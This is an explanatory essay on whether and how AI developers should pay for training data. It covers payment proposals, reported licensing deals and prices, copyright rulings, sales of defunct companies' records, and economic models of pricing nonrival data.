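# Paying for AI training data: can markets price contributions whose later value is unknown?

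## What would it mean to pay people for training data?

Training data are the writing, pictures, recordings, ratings and records from which a company builds an AI model. Most contributors, the people whose work or behaviour went into these data, have received no money for it. Since about 2013 a loose group of computer scientists, economists and lawyers has argued that developers, the companies that train the models, ought to pay. After developers trained chatbots on much of the public internet, the argument moved from speculative books into courtrooms and licensing deals. Supporters of payment disagree about whom to pay and for what, and some would not try to work out what any one person's data were worth.

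### How training uses data

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Pretraining, the first stage of training, largely determines their values. The developer collects text and splits it into tokens, each about a word or part of a word. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model learns grammar, facts and the habits of particular writers this way, and stores them all in the same parameters. The finished model contains no record of which author's text changed which parameter, and this causes much of the difficulty over payment.

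Post-training comes after pretraining and uses far less data, chosen with more care. People may write sample answers for the model to train on. They may also compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one; the developer then trains a second model to predict these judgements and uses its scores to train the first to give answers people prefer. Or the developer sets tasks with a checkable result, such as a program that must pass certain tests, and adjusts the model's parameters to make it more likely to repeat what it did on successful attempts. Post-training has perhaps thousands of contributors, compared with many millions for pretraining, and the developer or its supplier usually knows who the post-training contributors are because it hired them.

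Training data come in roughly four kinds. The first is existing works, such as books, journalism, songs, photographs and code made for other purposes. The second is the traces people leave online while doing something else. Some early advocates of payment, in Brookings' *Should we treat data as labor?*, gave the examples of tagging a friend in a birthday picture and asking Alexa to skip a song. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, describe the usual bargain for such data as an implicit exchange, in which a platform offers a free service and takes rights over the data through its terms of service. The third is ratings and examples made to order for post-training, whose makers do get wages or fees. The fourth is company records, such as emails, support tickets, case files and internal code. Employees produce them, the employer holds them, and outsiders mostly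 cannot see them.

These kinds of training data overlap. A long Reddit post is both a written work and a record of how someone spent an evening. The distinctions still matter because each proposal fits one or two kinds well and the rest badly.

### The proposals

The idea in its present form goes back to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the book *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), an extract of which was reprinted in Policy Options. Lanier argued that people should be paid for what others learn by observing them, whenever that knowledge "turns out to be valuable". If observing you helped a robot converse more naturally, for example, somebody would owe you money. Lanier proposed a universal system of micropayments, and hoped it would create a new middle class that earned part of its living from information as software took over other work.

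In 2018, *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, a short paper by Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues including Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, contrasted two attitudes to data. Under "data as capital", data are a by-product of consumption that firms may collect and own. Under "data as labour", data belong to the users who generate them, who are paid so that they will supply more and better data. In the paper's account, current practice is unfair and also wasteful, because companies coax feedback out of language learners, or out of people proving to a website that they are human, when they could be paying those who know the subject best.

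The paper attributes the lack of payment to monopsony, a market in which one dominant buyer can hold the price down. Weyl and the law professor Eric Posner developed the point in their book *Radical Markets* (2018). They argued that users earn nothing for their data beyond the free services they get in return, and that one user threatening to leave Facebook has no bargaining power. So they proposed data labour unions, which would bargain for their members, vouch for the quality of their data and help them improve it. A strike would also be a boycott, since the strikers are the audience for the advertisements. Posner and Weyl conceded that these unions, like traditional ones, might abuse their power.

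Developers already pay experts for examples and judgements. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas estimate that Mercor, one broker of this work, has annual revenue of $450 million. Ordinary users do not yet have a similar arrangement, and the same authors describe collective bargaining over data as nascent.

Lanier's later version, "data dignity", is more selective than the universal micropayments he proposed in 2013. His 2023 New Yorker essay *There Is No A.I.* gives the example of someone requesting an animated film of their children among talking cats in an oil-painted world. A tracing system would identify the painters, cat portraitists and voice actors who were uniquely essential to the result, and they would be acknowledged and "might even get paid". The billions of people whose data only helped teach the model grammar might get nothing at first, though unions, guilds and similar bodies could bring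 more of them into the scheme over time.

Data dignity depends on tracing a model's answers to their sources, which remains unreliable. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) further trained nine fairly small models on a collection built from 3,537 invented encyclopaedia articles, so that the true source of each answer was known. Their best method placed a true source among its top ten candidates 52% of the time, compared with 37% for the best ordinary search technique. Even a method with a perfect score would identify only a document that supports an answer, not how much money the document earned.

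Copyright owners make a different claim, based on property in a work regardless of the labour that went into it. This claim covers existing works but hardly any traces, since people don't hold copyright in actions such as skipping a song. Authors and *The New York Times* have sued OpenAI for training on their writing without permission. Music labels have sought royalties, which rise with later use or revenue, while many publishers have accepted a flat fee, which is fixed at signing. Both kinds of payment go to the rights holder, which is often an aggregator, a publisher or platform that sells access to many people's work. Of 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, seven paid the original creators.

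The last group of proposals would pay everybody. In February 2019 Gavin Newsom, then governor of California, called for a "data dividend" for the state's residents but did not describe what form it would take (Mehrotra, 2019, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Wants Google, Facebook to Share Profits*). *The AI Dividend* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2023, Schneier on Security) is more specific. It proposes that large companies pay a fee on what their models produce, starting at a tenth of a cent per word, into a fund that the government would split equally among all US residents, as Alaska does with oil money. Schneier and Raghavan expected each resident to receive a couple of hundred dollars a year. (At that rate, $200 implies 200,000 generated words per resident per year, or about 550 a day.) They rejected paying by contribution because tracing who had contributed what would be difficult and invasive,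 and paying people by the word would reward them for churning out drivel.

Company records have attracted less attention. In the *Yale Law Journal*'s online forum, Ajunwa proposed three ways to compensate workers whose data help automate their own workplaces: a stake in the gains, a system in which workers license the data themselves, or a guaranteed income paid from a fund that the firms finance.

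### Early objections

The most common objection is that the payments would be tiny. Klimes suggested in *A constructive critique of data as labor* that the average payout might be very small. Lanier's reply to this objection, quoted in a *Reason* review, was that people would collect "royalties on tens of thousands of little contributions" over a lifetime. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues responded by considering the total value of data. Each further observation soon adds almost nothing to an estimate of one fixed quantity. But they pointed out that machine learning takes on harder tasks as data accumulate, and some of those tasks cannot begin without a great many examples, so the value of more data may fall slowly or even rise. They admitted that the right share for data depends on facts nobody had yet measured.

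Even if they are right about the total, individual payments could still be small. If developers owed a billion contributors $10 billion a year, split equally, each would get $10. For most people the sums become interesting only if the division is very unequal, as data dignity in effect proposes, or if the pool is very large.

A second objection is that payment might change nothing. Digitopoly's *It is far from clear that requiring payments for data makes sense* (2018) explores this with a simple model. A user who provides *x* units of data gets a benefit *v(x)* from a service and bears a cost *c* per unit in inconvenience and lost privacy, so a monopolist can charge up to *v(x) − cx*. If a regulator orders the monopolist to pay the user *t* per unit of data, the service becomes worth *tx* more to the user, and the monopolist raises its price by *tx*, which cancels the payment. If the service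 is free and funded by advertising, the firm has no price to raise, and the required payment works like a minimum wage. Users may gain on each unit, but the firm will probably use less data, giving up some that users were happy to provide.

This applies to traces, which people exchange for a service. It hardly applies to a novelist whose book a developer copied, because the developer never provided the novelist a service whose price could rise.

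For traces, the advocates' main evidence for monopsony also weakens their claim that payment would make data more plentiful. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues reported early estimates from a Microsoft scheme that rewards people with loyalty points for searching on Bing, in which the number of searches barely responded to the reward. They read this as a sign of the buyer's power, since a firm can pay little without losing much supply. That is a fair reading, but it also means that paying more would bring in few extra searches. Their case is stronger on quality, which a count of searches does not measure.

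The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected on different grounds. It feared that Newsom's dividend would give people a "handful of dollars" and leave surveillance as it was, and that poorer people would sell privacy that richer people could afford to keep. EFF wanted stronger privacy law instead. Larger payments would not meet that objection and might strengthen it.

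### What a price is for

Whether a small payment is a failure depends on its purpose. In an ordinary market, a price serves several purposes at once. The price of wheat directs grain to the buyers who will pay most, rewards the farmer for last year's work, and helps the farmer decide whether to plant more. A payment for training data can serve one of these purposes without serving the others.

Paying the author of a 1998 novel today may be just, but the book already exists, so the payment can at most encourage future novelists who see that such payments happen. It is also unclear whether a price should determine who uses the book, since any number of developers can train on it without using it up, and a price that deters one of them may be wasteful. Commissioned medical questions, by contrast, would not be written without a fee, and the fee has to cover the expert's time whatever the model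 later earns.

Some of the proposals do only one of these jobs. Schneier and Raghavan's dividend rewards people for data they have already supplied and deliberately leaves out any incentive to supply more. Data as labour is mostly about incentives; Posner, in *On cultural monopsonies and data-as-labor*, argued that the big companies would get better data by paying money for specific contributions. Lanier wants both. In his *New Yorker* essay, he noted that there were few virtual worlds for a model to learn from and suggested offering income and prestige to people who build them. Ten dollars a year would not be enough to get virtual worlds built, but it might still serve to acknowledge that the public owns a share in something.

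### Three ways of not knowing what data are worth

Each of these jobs gets harder when nobody knows the value of what is changing hands, and "nobody knows" can mean quite different things.

Sometimes the value of data is unknown because its later use doesn't exist yet. Suppose a voice actor in 2012 records phrases for a satellite-navigation company and signs away all rights for a fixed sum. Ten years later the company uses the recordings to train a voice generator. Nobody could have priced that use at the signing, but once the product is on sale the company can measure its revenue. Payment can then reflect the later use, but only if the contract provides for a royalty, a short licence or a right to renegotiate.

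Sometimes a contribution's value remains unknown even after the model is trained. Suppose a nurse's blog about treating wounds is among billions of pages in a pretraining collection, and the finished model answers questions about wounds rather well. The blog may have helped, or the textbooks may have been enough. To find out, the developer would have to train the whole model again without the blog, and the difference might be smaller than the ordinary variation between two runs. Everyone involved could be honest and have access to every document, and still not know. A royalty clause would not help because there is no figure on which to base the royalty. The parties need either a better method of measurement or an agreement to pay for something they can observe, such as hours worked.

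Sometimes the facts don't determine how to divide a payment, even when everyone knows all of them. Suppose one person writes 5,000 sentences in Welsh, another translates them into English, and a developer pays $1,000 for the pair to build a translation system. Neither half is useful for this alone, so each person can truthfully claim to have made a difference of $1,000. The translating took ten times as long, which makes an equal split seem less natural. The two need a rule for dividing the money, and they must either agree on one or accept someone's authority to impose it. The same problem applies to the developer's share, since its engineers and computers were also necessary.

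Lanier's 2013 phrase, "turns out to be valuable", fits the voice actor well, but applying it to the nurse requires a measurement that may never be available. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues hope to estimate the marginal value of each piece of data, meaning what it adds given all the rest. That would help the nurse but leave the Welsh writer and the translator in dispute. The dividend avoids the question of individual worth by giving residents equal shares from the start. People can still dispute whether that rule is fair. For instance, a Welsh translator living in Cardiff would receive nothing from the American fund, even though their sentences may be in an American model.

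## What do AI companies pay for data now, and what do those prices measure?

Developers and rights holders have signed contracts without settling any of these questions. The developers pay for something they can count, such as a year's access to an archive, a book, a minute of film or an hour of a doctor's time. The sums vary greatly, and the parties keep most of them secret.

### The deals on record

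*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 publicly reported data deals dated from 2016 to 2025. News accounts for 26 of them, images for 16, academic publishing for 15 and posts by platform users for 14. OpenAI was the buyer in 24. Only 16 of the 73 have a reported price, totaling $677.3 million. Six deals mention sharing revenue with the people who made the material, and only one of those has a public figure, $2,500 a book at HarperCollins.

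The total is less reliable than it looks. It counts all five years of News Corp's $250 million contract with OpenAI, but only one year of Reddit's deal with Google, at $60 million. Four of the 73 entries are lawsuits, including *The New York Times*' case against OpenAI.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that seven of 24 major deals paid the original creators. Their list also combines different kinds of transactions, including a legal settlement and Meta's $14.3 billion purchase of 49% of Scale AI, a company that organises data labelling. The two surveys sometimes disagree about the same seller. For Tempus, which licenses anonymised patient records, Jia and colleagues list $72.8 million, while Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list $200 million over three years. So neither six in 73 nor seven in 24 is a reliable rate for the whole market, though both counts suggest that aggregators usually don't pass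 the money on to the original creators.

The table gives prices for existing works and posts, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report them.

| Material | Seller and buyer | Price | Paid on to the makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | News Corp, OpenAI | over $250m for five years, part of it in credits for OpenAI's services | none |
| News | Le Monde, OpenAI and Perplexity | undisclosed | 25% to journalists |
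| News, recipes, sport | New York Times, Amazon | $20–25m a year | none |
| Forum posts | Reddit, Google | about $60m a year | none |
| Non-fiction books | HarperCollins, Microsoft | $5,000 a title | half to the author |
| Stock images | Freepik, unnamed AI firms | 2–4 cents an image, about $6m in all | none |
| Music | independent labels, European music-AI firms | €0.30–2 a track | yes |
| Unpublished video | individual creators, OpenAI and Meta | $1–4 a minute | yes |

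Creators tend to get paid when a deal covers separate works with known authors. HarperCollins could split $5,000 for a title with its author. Reddit has millions of authors, and none of them can withhold a post once the platform has sold access to it. Le Monde's journalists are an exception, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute to their union's leverage.

"Revenue share" can also mean less than it suggests. A HarperCollins author gets half of a fixed fee, and a Le Monde journalist gets part of what the newspaper receives. Jia and colleagues found no sign that payments under the big news contracts rise when the buyer retrains on the material or earns more from it. Judging by the public terms, these prices reflect downstream value (the later profit from training a model on the data) only through the buyer's guess at signing.

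Scarcity explains some of the differences in price. Any developer can train on LAION, a free public collection of captioned pictures, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that such free collections hold down what sellers can charge. A stock library competes with them, so its pictures sell for a few cents each, however much work they took. Unpublished video has fewer substitutes, but $4 a minute still would not cover the cost of shooting decent footage. People probably accept that price because they have already shot the footage and have no other buyer.

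Reddit's users keep the copyright in their posts and grant the company a broad licence, so Reddit's advantage over Google comes mainly from controlling its servers. Google pays $60 million a year for a continuing feed of posts, which it can use for search as well as training. Most of this price is for access to new posts, because if Google stopped paying, its models would still keep what they had learned from earlier ones.

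### Legal risk

When AI companies pay for books and journalism, they are partly paying for protection from lawsuits, and how much that protection is worth depends on the courts. American copyright law allows copying without permission when the use is "fair". Judges weigh several factors, including whether the copy serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original.

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco applied this test to language models within days of each other. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training on books and scanning purchased print books were both fair use. He did not extend fair use to the millions of books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites to keep in a permanent library. That claim was heading to trial as a class action, in which a jury could have awarded at least $750 a book, and up to $150,000 a book for wilful infringement.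 Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, and agreed to delete the pirated files.

The $3,000 is a poor guide to the going rate for training on a book, though people now quote it as one. It settled a piracy claim, after the judge had ruled that the training itself was lawful. Under the same ruling, a developer that bought each book second-hand for a few dollars and scanned it would have owed the authors nothing. The figure reflects the legal risk Anthropic created by how it got the books, and it would probably have been about the same if the books had barely improved the model.

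Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* because the thirteen authors who sued had not produced evidence that its models hurt sales of their books. But his reasoning was more favorable to authors than Alsup's. He wrote that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, since a model can flood the market with competing books, and authors with better evidence of this might win.

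Both judges refused to count lost licence fees for training as market harm because the argument is circular. A developer owes a fee only if the use needs permission, which is what the court has to decide. Stephanos Bibas had taken the other view in February 2025 in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, where a start-up had used summaries from a legal database to build a rival search tool. He counted harm to the potential market for training data against the start-up. If that view spread, each new licence would strengthen the legal case for requiring the next one, and prices might climb even if the text were no more useful. All these decisions came from trial courts and do not bind other courts.

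The HarperCollins deal dates from November 2024, before these rulings, when developers had no American decision on language-model training to rely on. The $5,000 paid for legal certainty as well as the text. The contract also limits how much the model may reproduce word for word. The parties have not published a breakdown of the price, so the share paid for legal certainty is unknown.

The *Times* has the strongest reasons to hold out. It sued OpenAI at the end of 2023, and News Corp signed with OpenAI a few months later. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Rob Kelly, a former publishing executive who keeps a list of 99 AI licensing deals, argues that the *Times* sued quickly because it had learned what its content was worth from an earlier $100 million arrangement with Google. The case was still open at the time of the interview,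 in September 2026, and Kelly expected OpenAI to settle before going public.

### From training to current access

Kelly's list also shows a change in what publishers sell. In 2024 the great majority of announced deals included training. Kelly now counts roughly 40 to 50 percent that emphasize training, and the rest increasingly cover retrieval, in which a system fetches an article to answer a user's question.

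Articles fetched to answer a question are easier to price than articles used for training. The system knows which article it fetched, so the AI company can pay per fetch or share the income from the answer. Yesterday's football results are also worth something today, whatever the model learned in training last year, and the seller can cut off the supply. Some publishers want customers instead of a fee for the text. Yelp's deal with OpenAI puts a request-a-quote button inside the answer, which turns someone looking for a plumber into a lead for Yelp. Kelly expects the *Times* to ask for something similar with subscriptions, games and recipes.

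Sharing income from AI answers has started slowly, however. ProRata, which promises publishers a share of what its AI answers earn, signed more than 500 news publishers in 2024. Its arrangement is one of the six revenue-sharing deals that Jia and colleagues found. The Media Copilot reported that, as far as Kelly knew in September 2026, ProRata's publishers had not yet received any money.

Kelly counts announced deals without weighting them by the amount paid, so the fall in training's share could partly reflect many small retrieval agreements. Developers may also be shifting their training budgets to commissioned work and private files. Kelly does not think they have run out of things to train on.

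### Work made to order

Data commissioned for post-training have the clearest prices in the market. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, a broker such as Mercor charges the developer the expert's hourly rate plus a margin for recruiting and checking work. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) cites public estimates of about $1 to $50 an hour for all kinds of data annotation worldwide. Experts earn more, and when Mercor raised money in October 2025, it said its contractors were paid more than $85 an hour on average.

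Hours worked and what the worker could earn elsewhere explain these prices well. A cardiologist is paid more than a student because the cardiologist has better-paid alternatives, and would be paid more even if the student's examples improved the model more. The data's later value matters to the developer's decision to commission the work but doesn't affect the contractor's pay. In exchange, the contractor bears none of the risk that the data proves less useful than expected. Copyright hardly affects the price either, since the contract transfers the rights along with the work.

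### Company files

The newest market is for companies' private records, and its prices are the hardest to interpret. Developers want these records for training agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. For example, a message reporting a failed login, the engineers' discussion of it, and the code change that fixed it together show how people completed a task.

Spirit Airlines, which went bankrupt, held the largest data sale on the public record so far. Google won the auction in August 2026 with a bid of $10 million, ahead of Mercor's $7.5 million. ITPro's *Google just spent $10 million in an auction for Spirit Airlines data* mentions a third, unnamed bidder and an opening price of around $5 million. According to PPC Land (2026), the court filings list 100 million emails, 500 million Teams messages, 516 collections of source code with about 30 million lines, and 667,563 requests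 for technical help. The lot includes employee records going back to 1986 but not customer profiles, call recordings or the loyalty scheme. If Google wanted only the emails and messages, it paid about 1.7 cents for each.

Google had only to outbid Mercor, so its winning bid would have been the same whether it valued the files at $11 million or $100 million. Spirit was bankrupt and could not wait for a better offer. The contract forbids Spirit to sell the files to anyone else, but lets Google pass them on to others who accept the same privacy terms. That right may be worth a good deal, since several developers could train on the same archive. On top of the price, Google pays for a third party to remove personal details, and it takes the files "as is" with no promise about accuracy.

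Buyers in the data trade generally face what Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call the verification paradox. They can't judge data without examining it, but once they have examined it, they could have copied it. Sellers of good archives therefore struggle to prove their quality, and buyers offer a price suited to an average archive.

Smaller companies' data sells for much less. One company had taken in more than $1 million for almost 100 sets of records from failed firms, typically at $10,000 to $100,000 each, according to heise online's *Lucrative internal data*, which cites *Forbes*. Those totals imply an average only a little above $10,000, so most sales must have been near the bottom of the range. Keelan Miskell, who closed a crypto start-up in 2026, got about $25,000 for its code and was waiting for perhaps $15,000 more for its documents and messages, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports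 Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the magazine's reporting.

Companies still in business want more for their data than defunct ones. Eight days after the software start-up Warmly announced that a larger firm was buying it, its chief executive turned down an offer from Mercor of up to $300,000 for its chats, files and meeting transcripts, according to 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Unlike a defunct firm, Warmly still had customers to upset, and any price it accepted would have had to cover the secrets in the files as well as the files themselves. The same report puts the data deals handled by one broker, Protege, at $100 million or more so far in 2026, against about $30 million in the same period of 2025. This growth is the best evidence that payment for training data has shifted rather than stopped.

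Even people in the business are unsure how much the archives improve a model. Nick Heiner, who leads the team building practice environments for agents at the data company Surge AI, says that one firm's chat history can be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined, if the conversations are varied and deep enough. According to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs*, no company has published tests comparing training on such records with the alternatives. The prices reflect buyers' guesses about the data's later value, and outsiders don't yet have the evidence to judge those guesses.

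The employees who wrote the messages are not parties to the sale, and the proceeds go to Spirit's bankruptcy estate. Their union objected on privacy grounds, arguing that the sale keeps the links between records, so someone could identify individuals. The court has postponed its hearing to September 9, ch-aviation (2026) reported. Google told Fortune (2026) that it would receive no personal information. The dispute is over confidentiality and has not so far produced a claim for a share of the $10 million.

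### What the text cost to write

Another way to judge these prices is to estimate the cost of producing the material again. Kandpal and Raffel did this for the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, which is slow typing but leaves no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to about a fifth of a cent per word, or about $150 for a 70,000-word novel and $2.1 billion for a trillion words.

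Even at this rate, the text was the largest expense for every model, by at least a factor of ten. It cost 300 times as much as the training run for GPT-4 and 6,000 times as much for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. By this method, the text for several recent models was worth over $10 billion. Kandpal and Raffel compared the cost of the text with the yearly revenue of ten developers. It exceeded a tenth of revenue for eight of them and total revenue for three. They meant the estimate to be low. By their method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* is worth $85,560, but the fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce before printing.

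HarperCollins's $5,000 is more than thirty times what the method would assign to a 70,000-word book, but far less than most authors would need to live on while writing one. Newspapers recover a smaller share of their costs. PPC Land reports that the chief executive of *The New York Times* put the cost of its journalism at close to $2 billion a year and treated that as a floor for licensing talks. Amazon's $20–25 million is about 1% of that. People who write ordinary web pages mostly get nothing, so the price of text has no steady relation to the cost of producing it.

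Developers have good reason not to pay the full replacement cost of their training text. Replacement cost limits what a sensible buyer pays for something it could have made again, but a developer facing a $10 billion bill would not commission trillions of words. It would train on less text, or on text that is free to use. The writers have also already done the work, generally for some other reward. Kandpal and Raffel's estimate of the replacement cost is best read as an argument about what developers owe for labour they relied on. It doesn't measure what the text added to any model's earnings.

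### Inferring a value where there is no price

*The Hidden Price of Data* (2025), by the economist Laura Veldkamp, describes a wider set of five methods for valuing data, and the deals above provide material for most of them.

One way to value data is to look up market prices. This is simple, but the data that firms sell openly differ from the data they keep, so the price of Freepik's pictures is a poor guide to the value of the search records Google has never sold. A second way is to add up costs, which is roughly what Kandpal and Raffel did for text. Veldkamp applies this method to the data people generate when they shop or browse. A shop that wants a customer's data lowers its prices slightly to get more sales, so the customer sells data and buys groceries at once and sees only the net price. Veldkamp would require firms to post two prices, one with the right to use the data and one without,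 and the difference would be the price of the data.

Some people would rather sell their data separately. Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026) reported that Verb, a marketplace where consumers sell personal data directly to companies, opened in August 2026. If it attracts enough buyers, it will produce the kind of visible price that Veldkamp wants, at least for the people willing to sell.

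A third method infers the value of data from what a firm spends to use them, since a firm would not hire engineers to work on data it thought useless. Meta paid $14.3 billion for just under half of Scale AI, about 21 times all the disclosed licence fees that Jia and colleagues found. Meta bought an organisation as well as data, but the price suggests that developers value the ability to get new data made far more than most existing archives. A fourth method infers the quality of a firm's information from its behaviour. The more closely a shop's stock matches what its customers turn out to want, the better its information must be. This method can assess a firm's data as a whole, but not the contribution of one customer's purchases.

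The fifth treats data as an asset worth the extra revenue it brings in, the downstream value that Lanier wanted to share. It requires an estimate of what the firm would have earned without the data. Veldkamp thinks this is more feasible in finance, where investors' trades reveal how much they knew. Google could try this with the Spirit archive by training one model with the files and one without, then comparing how well each handles an airline's technical problems. Google would still have to estimate how much more customers would pay for the better model.

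## What should data cost when any number of developers can use it at once?

Google and another developer could both train models on Spirit's emails, and neither would get less out of them. Economists call such goods nonrival because one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Most goods are rival. If one mill grinds a tonne of wheat into flour, no other mill can, so the price of wheat determines which mill gets it. Data doesn't need to be rationed this way. Another copy costs almost nothing, so little is saved when the price keeps a developer from buying one. But if the price is zero, nobody earns anything by producing the data.

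### Three buyers and one price

Suppose a company has 10,000 transcribed customer-service calls to sell, and three developers want them. A large chatbot company would gain $90,000 from training on the calls, a start-up that makes call-centre software would gain $30,000, and a two-person firm building a hotel-booking assistant would gain $6,000. If the seller has to charge every developer the same price, these are its main options.

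| Price | Buyers | Seller's income | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | large company | $90,000 | $36,000 |
| $30,000 | large company, start-up | $60,000 | $6,000 |
| $6,000 | all three | $18,000 | none |
| $0 | all three | $0 | none |

The seller earns the most by charging $90,000. The start-up and the two-person firm then go without the data and lose the $36,000 they would have gained from it, although supplying them would have cost almost nothing. Even the $6,000 price would shut out a student with $50. The buyers value the data so differently mainly because a slightly better model is worth more to a company with a hundred million users than to one with a thousand. A single price therefore tends to leave only the largest developer with the data.

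If the transcripts already exist, the $36,000 is the whole loss. If someone still has to make them, at a cost of $100,000, nobody will, because no single price brings in more than $90,000. They would be worth making, since the three developers together would gain $126,000.

Charging each developer exactly what the data are worth to it would solve both problems. The seller would collect $126,000, cover its costs and serve everyone, though it would keep the entire gain. It would also have to know the three values. Sellers of archives can attempt a rough version of this because they negotiate deals one at a time, can see how big each buyer is, and keep the terms secret so that the large company can't ask for the start-up's price.

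Buyers often don't know what a dataset is worth either. Hossain and Chen (2023), in *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality*, point out that its value lies mostly in how much it improves a model, which a developer may learn only after buying the data and training on them. Developers can also combine datasets from many sellers, and no buyer can realistically value every combination. Hossain and Chen think this is why working data marketplaces mostly post fixed prices instead of running the complex auctions that theorists study.

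### The theory of public goods

Economists studied this problem before anyone sold training data. In 1954 Paul Samuelson described goods that everyone enjoys in common, where one person's consumption leaves no less for anyone else. In 1955 he expressed the difference between these public goods and ordinary ones in arithmetic, which Knowledge Ecology International's *Social Goods* reproduces. If two people share a quantity *X* of bread, their portions add up to *X*, but each of them can consume the whole quantity *X* of a public good.

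A nonrival good is therefore worth producing if its combined value to everyone exceeds its cost, whereas a loaf of bread is worth baking if one person values it at more than it costs. The $100,000 transcripts are worth producing by this test, although no single developer would pay for them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* adds a second condition to the modern definition, that the supplier can't keep anyone from using the good. Streetlights meet this condition, but a film in a cinema doesn't because the cinema sells tickets. Economists sometimes call a good like this a club good. Files on a private server are also club goods, whereas an open web page is closer to a streetlight. The owner's technology and the law can move data from one category to the other, as encryption did for broadcasts.

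Being able to exclude people lets a seller earn money from data, but excluding them wastes some of the data's value. Lindahl pricing, named after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl, avoids this by charging each user according to the benefit it gets. One version would split the transcripts' $100,000 cost in proportion to their value to each user, so the large company would pay about $71,400, the start-up $23,800 and the two-person firm $4,800. All three would get the transcripts for less than they are worth to them.

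But each developer has to report its own value and can gain by understating it. If the start-up reports $6,000 instead of $30,000, the reported total is still $102,000, the transcripts still get made, and the start-up's share falls to about $5,900. If the large company also understates its value, reporting $60,000, the total drops to $72,000, which is less than the cost, and nobody gets any transcripts.

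### Who should own data that everyone can use?

Another approach is to change who does the selling. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, compare an economy in which firms own the data they collect with one in which consumers own them. Each firm in their model makes its own product, and each unit sold generates a unit of data, as a mile driven in a Tesla generates a record of the road. A firm's output is

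*Y = D^η × L*

where *L* is labour, *D* is data, and *η* measures how much data matter. In their main example *η* is 0.06, so a firm that doubles its data produces about 4% more with the same workers. The data come from two places:

*D = [αu + (1 − α)sN] × Y*

Here *u* is the share of its own data that the firm uses, *s* is the share of other firms' data that it can use, *N* is the number of firms, and *α* is the weight on its own data. Because data is nonrival, every firm can draw on the same shared pool at once, and the pool grows with *N*.

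Sharing data has two drawbacks. People dislike having their data used, and Jones and Tonetti assume this dislike is strong, equivalent to a 10% cut in a person's consumption when all of that person's data is shared with every firm. Sharing also helps competitors, because the more data other firms hold about a product, the more likely one of them is to take it over.

That second effect leads firms to hoard data. Selling data earns a firm money but raises its risk of being replaced, so it stops selling once the extra risk outweighs the income. When a newcomer replaces a firm in this model, the product carries on under a new owner, so consumers lose nothing and the loss falls almost entirely on the old firm's shareholders. Consumers who own their data have no reason to protect Tesla from Waymo, so they sell to both.

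The 2019 paper gives these results. Welfare combines consumption, its growth and privacy, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Arrangement | Share of data sold to other firms | Consumption | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 56% | 45.3 | 100% |
| Consumers own data | 49% | 44.7 | 99.5% |
| Firms own data | 13% | 40.7 | 92.5% |
| Data sales banned | 0% | 22.4 | 39.6% |

When consumers own their data, they sell slightly too little of it, because firms with some monopoly power mark up their goods, which pushes the price of data below its value to society. The outcome is still very close to the best possible, and consumer ownership does well over a wide range of assumptions about privacy and competition. Firm ownership does better only when consumers care a lot about privacy and firms have little to fear from competitors, and then by less than 1%.

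The exact percentages are less solid. In slides from March 2020, Jones and Tonetti gave 98.9%, 89.2% and 34.3% for the same three arrangements. They describe the exercise as an illustration, and they based *η* partly on what they call a casual guess that data account for about 5% of the economy. The result for a ban also depends heavily on scale. At the paper's baseline values, there are more than 80,000 firms and other firms' data are as useful as a firm's own, so a ban leaves each firm with less than a ten-thousandth of the data it would have had if firms had sold even 13% of theirs. This is a good reason to doubt that a real privacy law would reduce welfare by anything like 60%.

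The ranking of the two kinds of ownership is more believable, but it doesn't show that people get rich from selling data. By the paper's formulas, consumers who own their data earn a little under 5% of the value of what they buy, but firms raise their prices by the same amount, so the payments cancel out, much as in Digitopoly's model of a monopolist that must pay its users. Consumers are better off because more firms use the data to make better products.

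### Where training data differ from the model

Jones and Tonetti assume that every purchase generates data as a by-product. This fits the traces people leave online, but not novels or sets of medical questions, which people have to write deliberately. In their model, a low price leads consumers to share less of the data that already exist. But a low price for work made to order means that the work never gets done, and the model doesn't show how much a developer must pay to prevent that.

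Jones and Tonetti also assume that every firm knows how much data helps, that one unit is as good as another, and that all firms benefit equally. Developers don't know these things about the archives they buy. Without a known value, a consumer can't tell whether an offer is fair, and a developer can't tell whether the consumer's price is worth accepting. They offer some evidence that more data keeps helping. In image-recognition experiments using between 10 million and 300 million pictures, errors fell by roughly 6% each time the number of pictures doubled. But those figures are for data in bulk and can't be used to value one photographer's pictures.

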